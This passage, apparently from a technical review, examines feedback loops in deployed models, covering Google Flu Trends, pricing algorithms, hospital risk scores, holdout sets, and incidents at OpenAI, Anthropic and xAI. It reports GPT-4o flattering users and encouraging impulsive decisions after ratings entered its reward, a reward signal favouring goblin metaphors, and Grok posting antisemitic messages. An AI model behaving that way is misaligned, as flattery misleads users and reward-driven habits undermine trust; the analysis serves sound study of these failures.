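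The German data fit this explanation. After both stations in a market had adopted the software, each was more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to match its price increases. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted it. Programs that followed a fixed rule would probably have raised margins sooner, so the delay suggests that the software was learning. This evidence is indirect because the researchers could not inspect the software or see when it updated. They also stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

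Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, reports that the handful of Swedish stations that use AI to set prices have somewhat lower margins on average, although they charge relatively more during the afternoon peak. This differs from the German results but does not necessarily contradict them. With so few adopters, a Swedish station that uses AI will rarely have a rival that does too, and German stations that adopted alone in two-station markets did not raise their margins either.

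The Swedish study also leaves the cause uncertain, because fast matching can occur without learning. Three of the four major chains there use algorithms with fixed rules, and in markets with two stations, algorithms respond to price cuts faster than people do. The year-long delay in Germany is the main reason to think that learning mattered there, but a record of software updates would be much stronger evidence.

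### The link to the next model

None of these field studies followed a loop through a full round of retraining. The Los Angeles trial and the search experiment measured how outputs changed behaviour, but not how that behaviour changed a later model. The SPARRA team fitted a new model to data that the old one had influenced, but had no uninfluenced data for comparison. The pricing programs in Germany may have gone through many rounds of learning, but the researchers saw only the prices.

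Combining results from different systems can't fill this gap. Multiplying the effect of rank on Google clicks by the effect of clicks on YouTube's recommendations would not give the loop gain of either company. To measure that gain, an operator would have to train one version of a model on data from its own use and another on comparable data free of its influence, and compare their outputs. Outside researchers usually can't do this because they have no access to the training data or process. The operator has both, but must keep some cases free of the model's influence before retraining begins.

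## Reported incidents

When a deployed model fails in public, its operator sometimes explains what happened during training. To attribute the failure to a feedback loop, an investigator has to identify how the model's outputs could have returned to the system, show that they did, and consider other possible causes. The evidence for some of the best-known incidents falls short on at least one of these points.

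### Flu estimates from a changing search engine

Google Flu Trends used counts of certain Google searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Its developers built it to predict the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which typically appear about two weeks late. Its estimates were more than 50 per cent too high in the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 they were more than double the CDC's. Between August 2011 and September 2013, they were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

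Google's changes to its search engine probably contributed. In June 2011, the company announced that it was suggesting additional searches, so a general search about flu could bring up a suggestion to look for treatments. In February 2012, it announced that searches for symptoms such as fever and cough would return possible diagnoses. If 1,000 people with flu each made one search that the predictor counts, and a suggestion led 600 of them to make another, the count would rise by 60 per cent without any increase in the number of people ill.

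The timing fits, since the long run of overestimates began about two months after the first announcement. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold also closely tracked the predictor's errors. But this evidence is only correlational. Google never published the 45 search terms that the model used, so outsiders couldn't check whether the suggestions affected those terms.

The most common rival explanation is that alarming news coverage led healthy people to search for flu. That could account for one winter of overestimates, but not two years of them. The model may also have been fragile from the start. Its developers had looked through 50 million search terms for the best match to 1,152 data points, and had to discard terms that merely follow the seasons, such as those about high school basketball. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow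 the usual seasonal pattern. A poor choice of terms could cause large errors, but it doesn't easily explain why nearly all of them were overestimates.

Even if the search engine caused the whole error, Google Flu Trends was part of a loop only if its own estimates changed what people searched for, and there is no good evidence that they did. A loop within the search engine is more plausible. Google usually bases its search suggestions on what other people have searched for, so popular searches become more popular, and Google Flu Trends counted those searches. Its developers were in much the same position as a hospital team whose training labels have changed because of someone else's model.

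The CDC's independent figures revealed the error and could be used to correct it. A model that combined Google's estimates with older CDC figures and Google's recent errors had less than half the average error of Google Flu Trends. Even a projection from the older CDC figures alone was more accurate than Google's estimates.

### Habits that ChatGPT learned from its own answers

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

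OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained a ChatGPT update using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

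A change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 6.6. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 7. The flattering answer scores higher once ratings exceed 40 per cent of the total, even though no one has decided to reward flattery.

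*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks about a business plan can rate a flattering answer immediately, but may not learn for months whether the plan works.

Like the click loop on a video site, this loop is direct, because users can rate only the answers they get. OpenAI confirmed that ratings entered the reward, but did not establish how much of the flattery they caused. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and the company's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. To separate these causes, it would have to train the same update with and without the ratings, much as Meta varied the weight on heart reactions in its chatbot experiment. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the incident doesn't show what would have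 happened if the company had trained another version on users' ratings of the flattering one.

The checks before release missed the problem partly because they relied on feedback similar to that used in training. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but the trial used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and a model trained to earn good ratings was likely to do well. Offline tests also generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used for release decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

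Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day, it began restoring the previous version of the model. It then decided to test for sycophancy before future releases and give more weight to hands-on testing, and committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. These measures should help catch a flattering model before it reaches the public, but they don't stop ratings from pushing training towards flattery.

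The evidence for a loop is better in a case reported by OpenAI. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company noticed that its models were increasingly mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality with a playful style. A reward signal meant to encourage that style tended to favour creature metaphors. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined, the signal scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problems.

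Conversations with ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of its responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other conversations. A general fashion for goblins on the internet would probably have affected the personalities more evenly.

The habit still spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion as in answers with it. For example, if a tenfold rise takes goblin mentions from 1 in 100 Nerdy answers to 1 in 10, the same rise elsewhere might take them from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which is much harder to notice.

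The feedback loop comes from OpenAI's use of model-generated answers in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples. Once the reward has made goblins more common, some of these examples contain them, and training on those examples reinforces the habit. The spread of the habit from one kind of conversation to another is not itself a feedback loop, since it can happen within a single training run. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit.

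There is strong evidence that the habit had returned through the training data, but it does not show how large an effect this reuse had. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. However, OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected the new model directly. Training one version with the creature examples and another without them would separate the two effects.

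How often ChatGPT used the word "goblin" is also uncertain. Its use rose by 175 per cent after the GPT-5.1 launch, but OpenAI gives no absolute figure. An increase from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 answers would match that percentage, and few users would have noticed it.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward for creature words and filtered out training data that contained them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins. Filtering by word has limits, because most uses of "frog" in the data turned out to be legitimate. It also works only after someone has noticed the habit, and a tendency to agree with users is harder to find by searching for a word.

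### Outputs that returned through the public web

A company can inspect its own fine-tuning data, but model outputs can also reach later models through websites it doesn't control. Small languages are particularly vulnerable because they have little other text online. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces a Wikimedia committee's September 2025 decision to close the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia.

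Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to the Greenlandic Wikipedia over two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Some came from experimental translation programs and, more recently, from tools such as Google Translate, which frequently produced nonsense. The only active administrator had to find and delete this text.

If developers train a translation system on machine-translated Wikipedia articles, it can learn the mistakes of earlier systems, and people can then use it to write more articles. This direct loop is plausible because Wikipedia is a common source of training text. It would be much stronger in a small language. For example, 500 new machine-translated articles would make up less than 0.01 per cent of an encyclopedia that previously had seven million articles, but a third of one that previously had 1,000.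 If machines write nine of every ten new articles, the upper limit on bias that Taori and Hashimoto proved is ten times the amount that a single training run can add.

The committee's decision documents only the first half of this loop, that machine-generated text entered the encyclopedia. It does not establish that a later translation system trained on that text or repeated its errors. A simpler explanation for the poor translations is that developers have very little good Greenlandic text to train systems on. A convincing demonstration would trace a particular mistranslation from an article into a training dataset and then into a new system's output.

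Closing the encyclopedia stops people from adding to it but doesn't remove the copies that developers have already downloaded. The committee also cited the lack of a community and an apparently negative attitude in Greenland as reasons for the closure, so the closure doesn't measure damage from a feedback loop. In March 2026, the English Wikipedia, which has far more editors to check its articles, banned the use of language models to write or rewrite article content, with an exception for machine translation from other Wikipedias.

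Anthropic found a more complete loop in its own training data. Researchers had published about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment in which an earlier Claude model responded to fictional scenarios about its own training. In the Claude 4 system card, a May 2025 report on the models' testing, Anthropic describes how these transcripts entered the pretraining data for Claude Opus 4, the very large body of text used in the first stage of training. The transcripts in that data lacked the instructions that had set up the fiction, so an early version of the new model sometimes presented details from the scenarios, including its supposed connection to an invented company, as facts about itself.

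Anthropic could identify the source because the details were so specific. These details appeared mostly when a prompt used the experiment's unusual format or raised a subject from its scenarios. The model might have learned some of them from the research paper or articles about it, but the effect of the format suggests that they came from the transcripts. Anthropic thinks the number of transcripts and their resemblance to a format it uses later in training both contributed. After several small experiments, it concluded that the transcripts were very unlikely to have affected the model's behaviour more broadly.

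To correct the problem, Anthropic trained the model on prompts from the experiment, paired with responses based on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that the transcripts had not influenced. This removed most of the invented details. The fix also used model behaviour as training data, but this time Anthropic chose the source and knew it was free of the error.

Anthropic also started adding canary strings to the transcripts it publishes, which are distinctive codes that developers can search for to exclude a document from training data. They work only if developers look for them and people who copy the text also copy the code. The strings came too late for Claude Opus 4. The loop had already damaged its training data, and Anthropic could no longer reliably use tests based on the same experiment, which it had used with earlier models.

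The effect may fade in later models even if the transcripts stay in the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which were also trained on the transcripts, invented similar instructions but did not follow them. Later versions invented such instructions much less often, although Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to stop.

A model that searches the web can take in its own outputs within days. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update containing outdated code, which made Grok susceptible to existing posts by X users, including extremist posts. This explanation of the original messages does not require a feedback loop, because other people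 could have written all the posts that influenced Grok.

In a statement on 15 July, quoted in Willison (2025), xAI said that its new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the internet and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". An earlier answer had become a joke that influenced later answers without any retraining. This feedback loop is hidden because it ran through people's reaction to the original posts.

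xAI's statement is short, but the name is so unusual that the model is unlikely to have found it anywhere else. The original posts were also probably too recent to have been in its training data. In an earlier post, Willison (2025) had suggested that Grok, when asked for its own opinions, searched for views that it or Musk had previously expressed. Searches for Musk's views don't create a loop of this kind, since those views aren't the model's outputs, but searches for Grok's past opinions can.

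To fix the problem, xAI changed Grok's system prompt. It instructed Grok to analyse questions independently instead of relying on the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI. It also told Grok not to search the web for questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and not to trust outside sources on those subjects. The changes address questions about Grok itself, but a search on any other subject could still return text that Grok wrote.

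### Comparing the cases

The table rates the evidence that each loop closed. Evidence is strong if someone found recognisable traces of earlier outputs in later training data or answers, partial if the operator confirmed the path without tracing particular outputs, and weak if at least one link in the path is an assumption.

| Case | Path back to the system | Kind | Evidence of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
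| Google Flu Trends, 2011–13 | Search suggestions may have changed the searches that the predictor counted | Hidden | Weak |
| Greenlandic Wikipedia, 2025 | Machine-translated articles may have become training text for translation systems | Direct | Weak |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers became a reward signal | Direct | Partial |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–26 | Model-generated answers became fine-tuning examples | Direct | Strong |
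| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Published transcripts entered the pretraining data | Direct | Strong |
| Grok, 2025 | A meme about earlier posts appeared in search results | Hidden | Strong, but without retraining |

These incidents are a poor guide to how often feedback loops occur, because people notice the conspicuous ones. In all three cases with strong evidence, the returning output contained a word or name odd enough for people to recognise. A hospital model whose risk estimates drift down by two points gives people no such word or name to notice. A company that finds a loop in its own data may also never publish the finding.

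## What monitoring and untouched data can reveal

Hospitals usually check for slow drift in a model's risk estimates by comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes at regular intervals and investigating if they diverge. This comparison can show that something has changed, but it doesn't reliably show why, or whether patients are better or worse off.

### Why a change in accuracy is hard to interpret

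In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) tracked two models in daily use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One of them, LACE+, estimates a patient's risk of readmission within 30 days. Each month, they divided the number of readmissions by the number the model had predicted. The ratio showed no trend for two and a half years, but may have fallen in the last year of the study. Davis and colleagues note that the hospital might have become better at preventing readmissions, or the model might have become miscalibrated. A feedback loop is an unlikely cause, because Vanderbilt used LACE+ to benchmark quality, not to choose treatments. If doctors had acted on the scores, a loop would have been another possible explanation for the apparent fall.

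The other model predicts suicidal behaviour. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021, that number rose to 136 because Vanderbilt had started using the model on a much broader group of patients, not because the model had deteriorated. For the original group, the number was still 22. The team could explain the rise because they knew when the hospital had changed its practice.

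Drift detectors automate this kind of monitoring by testing whether a model's error has changed by more than chance would explain. Ordinary detectors measure only the size of the change and don't distinguish outside causes from the model's own influence. Davis and colleagues list separating the two as an open research problem, and the review by Fybish and Susnjak includes a detector, CB-PDD, designed to do this.

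*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) shows how treatment distorts the usual performance measures. If follow-up appointments prevent half of the readmissions among flagged patients, they halve the share of alarms that appear correct, even though the model is as good as before. Among patients without an appointment, the model's low-risk predictions look more reliable than they are, because doctors have picked out many of the riskiest patients for follow-up.

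In simulations, Feng and colleagues made the model suddenly less accurate after 500 patients and compared how quickly different monitors raised an alarm. A monitor that ignored the effect of appointments was the fastest when accuracy fell for everyone, partly because the appointments had already made the model look worse. In other settings it was among the slowest. The best monitor that adjusted for treatment checked whether predictions were overconfident in any group of patients. It can use ordinary hospital records, but only if they include everything that affected both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome.

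*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives two hypothetical examples in which accuracy misleads in opposite directions. In one, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will probably develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the prediction looks like a false alarm.

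The other example concerns ECMO, an artificial lung that hospitals reserve for patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 estimates a 9 per cent chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Over the next five years, doctors withhold ECMO from such patients and they die, so the retrained model puts the chance of survival for this group at 0 per cent. The hospital would not discover that improvements in ECMO could have saved some of them.

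Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often doctors follow a model's recommendations. If they usually do, the model's accuracy may be falling because treatment is preventing the outcomes it predicts. But the records would look the same if the patients had never needed treatment, so the hospital also needs evidence that the treatment works.

### Better rankings and more deaths

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model that causes harm even without being retrained. A hospital has always given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only patients with a good outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing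 tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours:

| | Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
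| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

Under the new policy, thirty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises. Under the old policy, if a random survivor is paired with a random patient who died, the survivor has the slow tumour and the other patient the fast one in 36 per cent of pairs. In another 48 per cent, both have the same type of tumour. These ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, 57 per cent of pairs are ranked correctly and 37 per cent are ties, so the AUC is 0.75. The model's predictions have not changed, but outcomes now differ more between patients with slow and fast tumours, which makes patients easier to rank.

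A beneficial model, by contrast, can lower its own AUC. Suppose that without preventive treatment, 10 of 100 low-risk people and 40 of 100 high-risk people would have a heart attack. If a hospital gives the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk, it prevents 20 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. Managers who judged the models by AUC would keep the radiotherapy policy and abandon this one.

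Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the direction of the change in AUC shows whether a model did harm, provided the hospital also knows its previous policy:

| Patients treated under the model | Previous policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good outlook | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
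| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The model's accuracy before deployment does not appear in the table because it has no bearing on the result.

The proof assumes that one feature divides patients into two groups, that the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody, and that it now treats exactly one group, chosen by a threshold on the predicted outcome. It also assumes that the proportions of the two groups stay the same. Only one group's care then changes, so any change in AUC must come from that group. Real hospitals usually treated some patients in both groups before, and their models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend the table only for retrospectively judging a model that a hospital deployed without a proper evaluation. Their numerical experiments show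 that a model can do harm while its AUC rises, even without extreme treatment effects, and that the rise can exceed 0.1. This failure differs from the one in Adam and colleagues' simulation, where AUC stayed level while false alarms multiplied.

Checking calibration would have exposed the problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model still predicts 50 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20 per cent survive. But the heart-attack model loses its calibration too, because it predicts 40 heart attacks in a group that now has 20. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then for each group either the treatment stayed the same or it had no effect. A hospital that requires calibration to stay unchanged would therefore reject any model that helps patients.

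The theorem depends on the same simple setting. In a model with many features, different kinds of patients can have the same score, and harm to some can cancel out benefits to others. The model could then stay calibrated even though it had changed many outcomes.

When calibration fails, comparing outcomes with predictions shows whether patients are doing better or worse than expected, but not whether the model is responsible. A new drug or a harsher winter could also cause the difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed guidance from American and European medicines regulators and found that it still concentrates on monitoring predictive performance. They would prefer that hospitals track treatments and outcomes, and ideally give the model to only some caregivers, chosen at random.

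### What logs alone can show

Operators often have only records collected after the model was deployed. Watermarks can identify some model-written text in such data, but no such mark shows what caused a loan default or a film rating.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, investigate when past records are enough to learn how a prediction affects its own outcome. The quantity they want is

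M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

An operator could work out the effects of a new model before deploying it if they knew the expected outcome Y for a person with features x when that person's prediction is set to ŷ.

Most models always give the same prediction to people with the same features, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Suppose a lender scores each borrower's debt from 0 to 1 and uses that score, x, as the predicted risk of default, ŷ. Borrowers with higher predictions are charged higher interest rates. In the lender's records, the actual risk is 0.6x. Debt alone might account for all of that risk, or debt might contribute 0.2x and the prediction, through the interest rate, 0.4ŷ. Since ŷ always equals x under this model, both explanations fit the records equally well, however many the lender collects. But if a new model halved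 every prediction, the risk would stay at 0.6x under the first explanation and fall to 0.4x under the second.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three conditions, any of which can solve this problem:

- Predictions contain some randomness. Borrowers with the same debt then get different predictions, and a systematic difference in their default rates must come from the predictions. The records support conclusions only about predictions that such borrowers had some chance of getting. Regulation generally prevents lenders from setting interest rates at random.
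- The model is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcomes. If the lender's model predicts x + x², and debt itself has a straight-line effect, any curve in the default records must come from the predictions. This fails if the effect of debt is curved too, and the same records can't rule that out.
- The model gives a small number of distinct outputs, such as "high risk" and "low risk". Borrowers just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical, so a jump in defaults there shows the effect of the label. Further from the cutoff, the estimate is valid only if the label affects everyone equally.

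Some hospitals could estimate the effect of their alerts without changing anything, because their software shows an alert only when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. *DEPLOYR* (2023), a framework for running models inside medical record systems, suggests comparing patients just above and just below that threshold. The result would apply to borderline patients, who may respond differently from the most seriously ill.

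Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their conditions on census data with simulated effects. They trained a model that used the old predictions as an extra input, then checked how well it forecast outcomes after a different model was deployed. When at least one condition held, it did about as well as a model trained on data from the new deployment. When none held, it did worse than a model that ignored the old predictions, because it attributed the whole outcome to them. Adding logged predictions as an input is therefore not safe by default.

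All of these results assume that a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns. They don't cover applicants who change their features to get a better score, or traffic forecasts, where one driver's route affects other drivers' journeys. Even when the assumptions seem reasonable, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise using the estimates to make small changes to a model, not to justify a very different one.

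### Separating recommendations from tastes

In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) estimate what users' ratings would have been without the recommender. They use only a single table of the users' actual ratings, with no dates and no record of what the site recommended.

Their method breaks the table down into patterns, such as a tendency for people who like one action film to like others. A recommender that suggests similar items strengthens these patterns, and the strengthened patterns shape its next suggestions. If a pattern has true strength s, and users follow recommendations with probability α, the loop gain for that pattern is αs² and its observed strength is

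s/(1 − αs²)

With α = 1, a pattern of strength 0.5 appears as 0.67, while one of strength 0.9 appears as 4.7. Sinha and colleagues reverse the formula to recover the original strengths. They then count the ratings that differ most from the corrected ones as influenced by the recommender.

The formula works only if the gain is below 1, so the method assumes that there is no runaway loop. It also assumes that the site recommends items similar to those a user has already rated, that users follow its suggestions at a constant rate, and that the recommender leaves each user's average rating roughly unchanged.

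On real data, the estimates came out in a plausible order:

| Dataset | Known source of feedback | Ratings classed as influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes, two versions) | None | 4% and 5% |
| Music Lab without download counts | None | 11% |
| Music Lab with download counts | Visible popularity | 15% |
| Netflix | Recommender | 27% |
| MovieLens (three versions) | Recommender | 28%, 30% and 38% |

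The estimate of 11 per cent for Music Lab without download counts suggests that the method can produce false positives. The estimate for the version with counts is only 4 percentage points higher, so most of it may not reflect feedback. The method also gave higher scores to wine and beer ratings than to food ratings, which surprised Sinha and colleagues. They suspect that shared features, such as a wine's age, make people's ratings alike. If so, the method counts common tastes as a recommender's influence.

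They also infer that Netflix's recommender probably matched users' tastes better than MovieLens's, because Netflix's score was lower. This is weak evidence, since the datasets differ in their users and films. If a recommender had changed what people enjoy, the method could not recover their earlier tastes. The method is useful for deciding which datasets to examine more closely, but not for correcting individual ratings.

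### Silent deployment

Data that the model has not influenced make most of these assumptions unnecessary. The simplest way to get such data is silent deployment, which hides the predictions from anyone who could act on them.

*The silent trial* (2022) describes a test of a model that detects kidney blockages in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. Because no doctor had seen the predictions, the team could rule out the model's own influence as a cause of the failure.

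Silent deployment can also reveal mistakes in how a team selected its training data. *DEPLOYR* gives the example of excluding patients using information that becomes available only after the model must make its prediction.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) reports six months of silent predictions for 1,052 admissions at GOSH, a London children's hospital. The hospital stored each prediction on admission and later compared it with the actual length of stay. These records could be a baseline if doctors later start using the model. There is still no standard way to run or report silent trials, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of how hospitals oversee their models.

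As Adam and colleagues pointed out, a silent trial cannot reveal a feedback loop. Its data also become outdated once the model goes live. Although the new model doesn't influence these data, an earlier model still can. If Scotland had tested version 4 of its emergency-admission score silently while doctors were still using version 3, the outcomes would have reflected the care that version 3 prompted.

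### How large a holdout set should be

While a model is in use, a holdout set can continue to provide data that the model has not influenced. For example, a hospital could randomly select some patients whose doctors will not see the model's score, and retrain the model only on those patients' records. These patients can still receive any treatment available to other patients.

Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute for untouched data. Their doctors may have decided against treatment because the patients looked healthy, and the records may not show this. Using these patients would then make the untreated risk look lower than it is.

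In Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, a group that includes Liley works out how many patients to hold out. If the set is too small, the next model will be inaccurate for everyone else. If it is too large, many patients go without a useful score. The total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the number of patients, n is the number in the holdout set, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient with a score trained on n cases. The cost could be the number of people who fall ill.

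Suppose 2.5 per cent of patients fall ill without a score and 2 per cent would with a perfect one. A score trained on n cases adds 5/n to that 2 per cent. For 100,000 patients, the totals are:

| Patients held out | Illnesses in the holdout set | Illnesses among the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50 | 2,205 | 2,255 |
| 5,000 | 125 | 1,995 | 2,120 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 1,845 | 2,095 |
| 20,000 | 500 | 1,620 | 2,120 |
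| 50,000 | 1,250 | 1,005 | 2,255 |

The best holdout size is 10,000 patients. Holding out 8,000 too few is as bad as holding out 40,000 too many, which illustrates why Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend erring on the large side. With this kind of learning curve, the best size grows with the square root of the population. For ten million patients it would be 100,000, or 1 per cent of the population instead of 10 per cent.

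They applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one estimate put the best holdout set at 10,271 pregnancies and another at 13,313, each about 3 per cent of the total. The expected numbers of cases were almost identical, at 8,172 and 8,164, so a hospital doesn't need to find the exact optimum. These figures are only illustrative, because the team had no access to the score's original data and estimated its learning curve from synthetic data.

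Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if hospitals never update a score, or update it naively, the harm from its errors grows at least in proportion to the population. With a holdout set of suitable size and frequent enough updates, the harm grows only as the population to the power of 2/3, so a population 1,000 times as large would have about 100 times the harm. The proof assumes that true risks change gradually and that a more accurate score always leads to better care. The second assumption is often untrue if doctors are too busy to act on the score.

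A model can also indirectly influence the cases held out from it. Doctors who see scores for most patients may learn which features raise the score and apply that knowledge to patients without scores. Assigning whole clinics to the holdout set would reduce this problem. On a social network, even holding out whole groups might not be enough, because people who get no recommendations still see what their friends share.

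### Exploration with recorded probabilities

With exploration, the operator makes some decisions at random across all users, instead of reserving some users for comparison, and records the probability of each decision. Analysts can then weight each outcome by 1 divided by the probability of the decision that produced it. This inverse-probability weighting is the same correction that the police urn needed.

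Suppose a video site gets 1,000 visits from film fans and 1,000 from sports fans, and wants to know how popular a documentary would be with all of them. Its model shows the documentary on 90 per cent of film fans' visits but only 10 per cent of sports fans' visits.

| | Film fans | Sports fans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 360 | 20 | 380 |
| Weight per click | 1/0.9 | 1/0.1 | |
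| Weighted clicks | 400 | 200 | 600 |

The raw click rate is 38 per cent (380 out of 1,000). The weighted estimate is 30 per cent (600 out of 2,000), which is what the site would have observed if it had shown the documentary on every visit. Each click by a sports fan counts as ten because the site showed the documentary on only one in ten visits by sports fans.

The disadvantage is that the estimate is noisy. With 100 showings, the number of sports fans' clicks would typically vary by about four, which changes the estimate by two percentage points. If the site showed them the documentary only 1 per cent of the time, it would have ten showings and an 11 per cent chance of no clicks. If it never showed them the documentary, weighting could not make up for the missing data. The method also fails if the site records the wrong probabilities.

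Feng and colleagues propose the same weights for monitoring a hospital model. Doctors would assign follow-up appointments partly at random, with known probabilities that still favour the recommended choice. In the study's simulations, randomising sped up detection when the model had become less accurate for patients with appointments, but slowed it when the problem was in patients without them, because there were fewer of these patients to learn from.

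Recorded probabilities also let analysts estimate how a new model would have performed on old cases, a method called off-policy evaluation. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends using it and silent trials to prepare for a randomised trial.

### Is it ethical to withhold a useful prediction?

Withholding recommendations from some users of a video site does them little harm, but withholding a score that might help a patient conflicts with a doctor's duty to act in that patient's interest. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept this but argue that the alternatives also harm patients. If a hospital never updates its score, it gradually becomes less accurate. If the hospital updates it naively, the new score can underestimate the risk of the patients who most need help. A holdout set limits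 the harm to a small group, while the other options expose all patients to it.

Chislett and colleagues assume that the score helps, so they cannot use the usual ethical defence of a medical trial, which is that doctors don't know which treatment is better. They appeal instead to the benefit to the whole population, which some people will reject as a reason to give an individual patient worse care.

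Asking for consent doesn't fully solve the problem either, because volunteers are unlikely to resemble the rest of the population. A model trained on them could be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Random selection without consent avoids this bias, but patients who don't know about the holdout set would reasonably expect their doctor to use every available tool. Selecting whole hospitals or areas gives patients in the same place the same care, but it makes care depend on where people live.

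Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether a holdout set is defensible depends on the model. They find it defensible for Scotland's emergency-admission score, which predicts events up to a year ahead and is only one of many things a family doctor considers. They reject it for the Epic Sepsis Model, which reassesses hospital patients every 15 minutes, because missing a single warning could be fatal and people that ill can't freely consent.

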